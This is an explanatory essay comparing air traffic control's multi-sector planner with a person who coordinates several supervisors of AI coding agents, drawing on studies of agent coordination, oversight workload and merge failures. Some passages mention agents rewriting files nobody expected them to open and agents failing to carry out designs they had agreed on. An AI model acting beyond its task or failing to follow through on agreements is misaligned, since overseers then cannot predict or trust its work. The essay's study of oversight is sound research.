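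A centre that is short of controllers has the most to gain from a three-person team, but it also has the fewest people to spare for simulator training and for testing new procedures.

### The 2025 plan

Europe still plans to introduce multi-sector planners, although adoption has been slow. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025) includes a deployment objective on automation, *SDO 4*, whose first action is to introduce new sector teams. In specific airspace configurations, these include one planner with two tactical controllers. Under the plan, air traffic providers are responsible for introducing the teams in en route airspace, although this type of team may also work in extended terminal airspace.

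A separate action covers speech recognition and attention guidance, which could help a shared planner who misses an instruction on one of the two radio frequencies. Software could recognise the instruction and show it on the planner's screen, so the planner would know why an aircraft was turning before the non-conformance alert appeared. Attention guidance could then direct the planner to the sector with the more urgent problem.

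Both tools would need to be reliable in busy traffic. If the software recorded the wrong cleared level, the planner might rely on it when approving another flight. A prompt about one sector could also distract the planner from the other. The tools might still make a team with two tactical controllers easier to manage, but the 2025 action does not extend the planner's responsibility to a third controller.

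## What the results suggest for one person coordinating several supervisors of AI agents

A person who coordinates several supervisors of AI agents may have a role similar to the multi-sector planner's. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing software, testing it and fixing the errors. In organisations where several people each supervise a group of agents, the supervisors correspond to tactical controllers and the agents to aircraft.

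The coordinator is needed when one supervisor's agents affect another supervisor's work, but does not direct the agents. Someone who runs ten agents alone is in the position of a tactical controller with ten aircraft rather than a planner.

A coordinator modelled on the shared planner would decide how the supervisors' work fits together. A coordinator modelled on the area flow planner would look for a supervisor who is about to receive more finished work than one person can check, and move some tasks elsewhere. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) calls this overload "verification congestion" and lists it among the ways several groups of people and agents can fail together.

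No published study appears to have tested one person coordinating several supervisors of AI agents. The nearest setting is in *Worse Together* (2026), where four people each own a change to the same software and write to one coordinator in the morning to ask that their change go through. Their messages are formatted as input to a language model, so the coordinator is probably an AI system.

### People who run several agents themselves

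The available studies mostly cover the supervisor's job. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight of them usually ran three. The most each developer had run on their own machine ranged from three to eight, although one also gave small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. All 14 found coordinating and monitoring the agents a burden.

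Long and colleagues then tested a planning screen and dashboard with 16 other developers. Each developer had 20 minutes to complete six small programming jobs with the tool and another 20 minutes for six similar jobs without it. At their busiest moment, they ran an average of 3.25 agents with the tool and 2.31 without it. They also completed 63% more jobs per minute with the tool. Their feeling of control over the agents hardly changed, at 4.31 out of 7 with the tool and 3.94 without it.

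The developers did not have to review code or merge it (combine separate changes into one program). Leaving out these steps was a sensible way to keep the sessions short, but a coordinator would be most concerned with how the changes fit together.

Other evidence suggests that supervisors often miss faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent on tasks, some of which had a hidden defect. They resolved the defect in 10 of the 36 tasks with one in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. People with more experience of AI agents did no better. A coordinator who accepts a supervisor's word that work is finished would therefore pass on many faults.

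Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 American workers in a wider range of jobs. Workers with high oversight demands reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026) reports that workers felt more productive with up to three AI tools and much less productive with four or more. These results are self-reported, and a survey cannot show whether the fourth tool caused the drop or whether people with unmanageable jobs tend to use more tools.

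### How agent work differs from air traffic

A flight crosses a sector boundary at a place and time that both controllers can predict. In the interviews by Long and colleagues, 11 of the 14 developers also drew boundaries, dividing the code or the tasks so that agents would not alter each other's work, and two more kept their agents on separate projects. But they had to draw new boundaries for each job, and a change to one file can still break a file on the other side. One developer found that sorting out overlapping work took longer than doing the jobs one after another would have.

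Agents are also harder to predict than aircraft. Controllers work with considerable uncertainty, as *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) points out, but an aircraft can reach only a limited range of positions in ten minutes. In the same time, an agent might finish its task, stop to ask a question or rewrite a file that nobody expected it to open. *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, contrasts a factory's standardised products with knowledge work, where people must keep choosing what to build and how to interpret the goal.

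Software can predict some conflicts between agents. The planning screen in the ParallelPilot experiment read the job descriptions and warned when two jobs would change the same file or when one depended on another. Developers rated their understanding of these links at 5.50 out of 7 with the tool and 3.44 without it. However, the researchers had built both sets of jobs around one shared file and one dependency, while a real list of jobs would contain links that nobody had planned.

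Controllers in neighbouring sectors see the same aircraft on their radar displays. People running agents often have only a row of text windows. One RISE director had seven open, with nothing to show how the agents' work was related. The ParallelPilot dashboard raised developers' ratings of how well they could see overall progress from 3.44 to 6.06, so a good display helps. But the dashboard covered only one person's agents, and a coordinator would need to see several people's.

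A common display also takes work to maintain. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) notes that people must make an effort both to share information and to read it, and that awareness is harder to keep when they are not talking live. It recommends sending updates only to those who need them and adding checkpoints at important moments. A planner's coordinations already resemble these checkpoints, because each flight needs an agreed level before it reaches the boundary.

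Common rules would be easier to create, because a company can give all its agents the same written instructions, much as a control centre has standing agreements. Nine of the developers interviewed had written reusable material of this kind, each for their own agents. Getting agents to keep to an agreement is harder. Pilots must follow a controller's instructions, but agents may not follow through on what they agree. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found pairs of agents that agreed on a correct design and still failed, in some cases because each left the merging to the other.

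The largest difference is in what counts as a conflict. Aircraft have a fixed minimum separation. The closest equivalent in software is a merge conflict, an alarm that appears when two changes alter the same lines. But when Mediratta and colleagues examined failures on tasks where two agents' code had to work together, they found that in 53% of them the code had merged without a conflict and then did not work. Outside programming there may be no alarm at all, for example when one team's agents write a contract that promises delivery in five days and another team's write a brochure that promises three.

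The coordinator's job is easier than the planner's in one respect, because a supervisor can usually pause an agent or undo its work, whereas an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Laurynas Adomaitis of RISE describes a two-week experiment in which agents made progress only once they were free to submit imperfect code and repair it later. He suggests accepting code that is 95% correct, though no controller could tolerate a 5% error rate. A coordinator can therefore leave some conflicts to be fixed afterwards, except where agents send emails to customers, move money or change a system that people are using.

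### Two supervisors of coding agents

Suppose two supervisors work on the same online shop and share a coordinator. The search supervisor has three agents improving product search, and the reports supervisor has three building sales reports. The tasks below adapt examples by Mediratta and colleagues.

| Search agent's task | Reports agent's task | Boundary crossing? | What the coordinator settles in advance |
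|---|---|---|---|
| Update a version number | Limit the size of a temporary store | No | Nothing |
| Make sorting ignore capital letters | Let the same sorting code run in reverse order | Yes, both change the same code | One design that does both, and who writes it |
| Write a function that looks up customers | Write a report that uses the function | Yes, one relies on the other | The function's name, inputs and form of answer |

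A boundary crossing is any task whose result depends on the other supervisor's work. The six agents might complete 40 tasks in a day with only three crossings, or ten tasks with eight crossings.

Mediratta and colleagues measured what happens when nobody settles such matters. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 pairs of tasks in several arrangements and counted how often the finished program fulfilled both tasks.

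| Arrangement | Both tasks change the same code | The two pieces must work together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| One agent sees both tasks and delegates each to another agent | 58% | 77% |
| The second agent starts when the first has finished | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents work at once and can send messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

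The second row comes closest to a coordinator who knows both supervisors' plans. Its advantage over the last row suggests that somebody should look at both tasks before work begins, and that being able to send messages is a poor substitute. But no people took part, and the delegating agent gave its instructions directly rather than through a supervisor. Across six combinations of other models and software, delegation raised the average from 19% to 46% on tasks that changed the same code, but only from 53% to 59% on tasks that had to work together.

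The coordinator can also ask one supervisor to wait, as in the third row. Waiting takes time, and on tasks that changed the same code, the second agent overwrote the first agent's work in 23% of handovers.

Suppose that at 10:00 a.m. the coordinator and both supervisors agree that the customer lookup will return a plain list. At 10:20, a search agent finds the list too slow, and the search supervisor tells it to make the lookup return entries labelled by customer number instead. The coordinator is sitting with the reports supervisor, where three agents are working steadily and still passing their tests, because those tests use sample data in the old format.

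The two supervisors combine their work at noon. If each of the three reports agents finishes a task every 20 minutes, they have completed 15 since the change. If a third of those use the lookup, five need to be redone. A coordinator who had followed only the search supervisor would have heard about the new format but might not have known how many reports relied on the old one.

An automatic test that ran both pieces together after every change would have caught this within minutes, much as a non-conformance alert warns a planner that an aircraft has left its expected path. The test would still miss a disagreement that nobody had thought to test for, such as whether the list should include customers who have closed their accounts.

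### Writers who compare agents with air traffic

Several writers have compared supervising AI agents to air traffic control, but they liken the controller to the person who runs the agents directly. Schwab (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs an Air Traffic Control Shift Model*, compares a developer with three agents to a controller watching three radar screens. For high-risk work, he recommends that people supervise in pairs for about two hours a day, write handover notes, and stop when the shift ends.

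Schwab's advice is based on the limits of human attention and does not depend on whether agents move like aircraft, so it is easier to adopt than the details of a planner's job. However, he draws on his own exhaustion from running several agents and gives no data to show that two hours is the right length.

MindStudio, which sells an AI tool for building apps, uses the comparison with air traffic control to argue that the number of agents matters less than how quickly and well a person makes decisions about them. The example is odd because centres split sectors when there are too many aircraft for one controller, however skilled that controller is.

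Another objection to the comparison is that a coordinator may lack a controller's authority. Controllers are trained and licensed, and pilots must obey their instructions. A coordinator who could not make a supervisor change an agent's task would be like a planner whose agreed levels the tactical controllers could ignore. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that companies often rely on users to keep agents safe without giving them the power or resources to do it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that organisations must assign oversight explicitly and train people for it.

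The coordinator may also have too little time. According to Surfing Complexity's *The coming coordination calamity* (2026), engineers will have to coordinate their agents on top of their usual coordination with colleagues. The same essay quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who cut middle managers because AI lets each remaining manager have more staff. Unlike a planner, those remaining managers would have to coordinate supervisors while also managing more staff, even though they might seem the natural people for the role.

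*The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) draws on a source of ideas outside air traffic control, research on managing people. On 23 hard mathematics problems, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35% as independent agents, 57% as a team of four and 78% in an organisation that worked in phases. These results are good evidence that the way agents are organised affects how well they perform, but they do not show how human supervisors should divide their work.

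### Findings worth testing

The most promising idea to carry over is that the amount of work crossing between supervisors limits how many of them one person can coordinate, since a planner's work grew with each added sector because of coordination across internal boundaries. Two supervisors who each run 20 agents on unrelated projects may need no coordinator, while two who each run two agents in the same code may need one all day. Researchers could test this by fixing the number of agents, varying the share of tasks that cross between supervisors, and counting how many pieces fail to work together.

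A shared planner can properly follow only one of the two tactical controllers' radio frequencies at a time, and so loses some of the informal monitoring that comes from sitting beside one person and hearing the work. A coordinator of several supervisors may lose it too. Written logs could replace some of it, but messages can be misleading. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), one worker said colleagues had stopped answering calls for help in a group chat because an agent replied first and they assumed it was dealing with the problem. A coordinator reading that chat could make the same mistake. Researchers could measure the effect of losing informal monitoring by changing one supervisor's plan halfway through and timing how long a coordinator takes to notice, first in the same room and then with only a dashboard.

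Adding a coordinator will probably increase communication, as the extra planners did in NASA's 2009 simulation. A test would need a comparison group in which the additional person supervises agents instead, to separate the effect of the coordinator's job from the effect of having an extra person.

### Numbers that do not carry over

The London trial's ratio of one planner to two tactical controllers depends on radio work, standing agreements and conflict tools that have no exact equivalent in agent work. The planner's 15-mile threshold and the area flow planner's 30 to 60 minutes depend on how fast aircraft fly and how well software predicts their paths.

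The staff saving does not carry over either, because supervisors of agents usually have no planners for a coordinator to replace. The coordinator is therefore an extra person, who has to justify the cost by reducing repeated work or faults.

TinyFish's *The Foreman Problem* reports that experienced controllers thought they could manage two to five autonomous drones, and warns that developers are trying to supervise far more agents than that. It gives no source for the estimate, and an agent can often wait for attention when a drone can't. The figures from agent studies also describe a different job from coordinating several supervisors. The average of 3.25 agents comes from 20-minute sessions with one supervisor and no merging, and the survey's limit of three is for AI tools, each of which might be running several agents.
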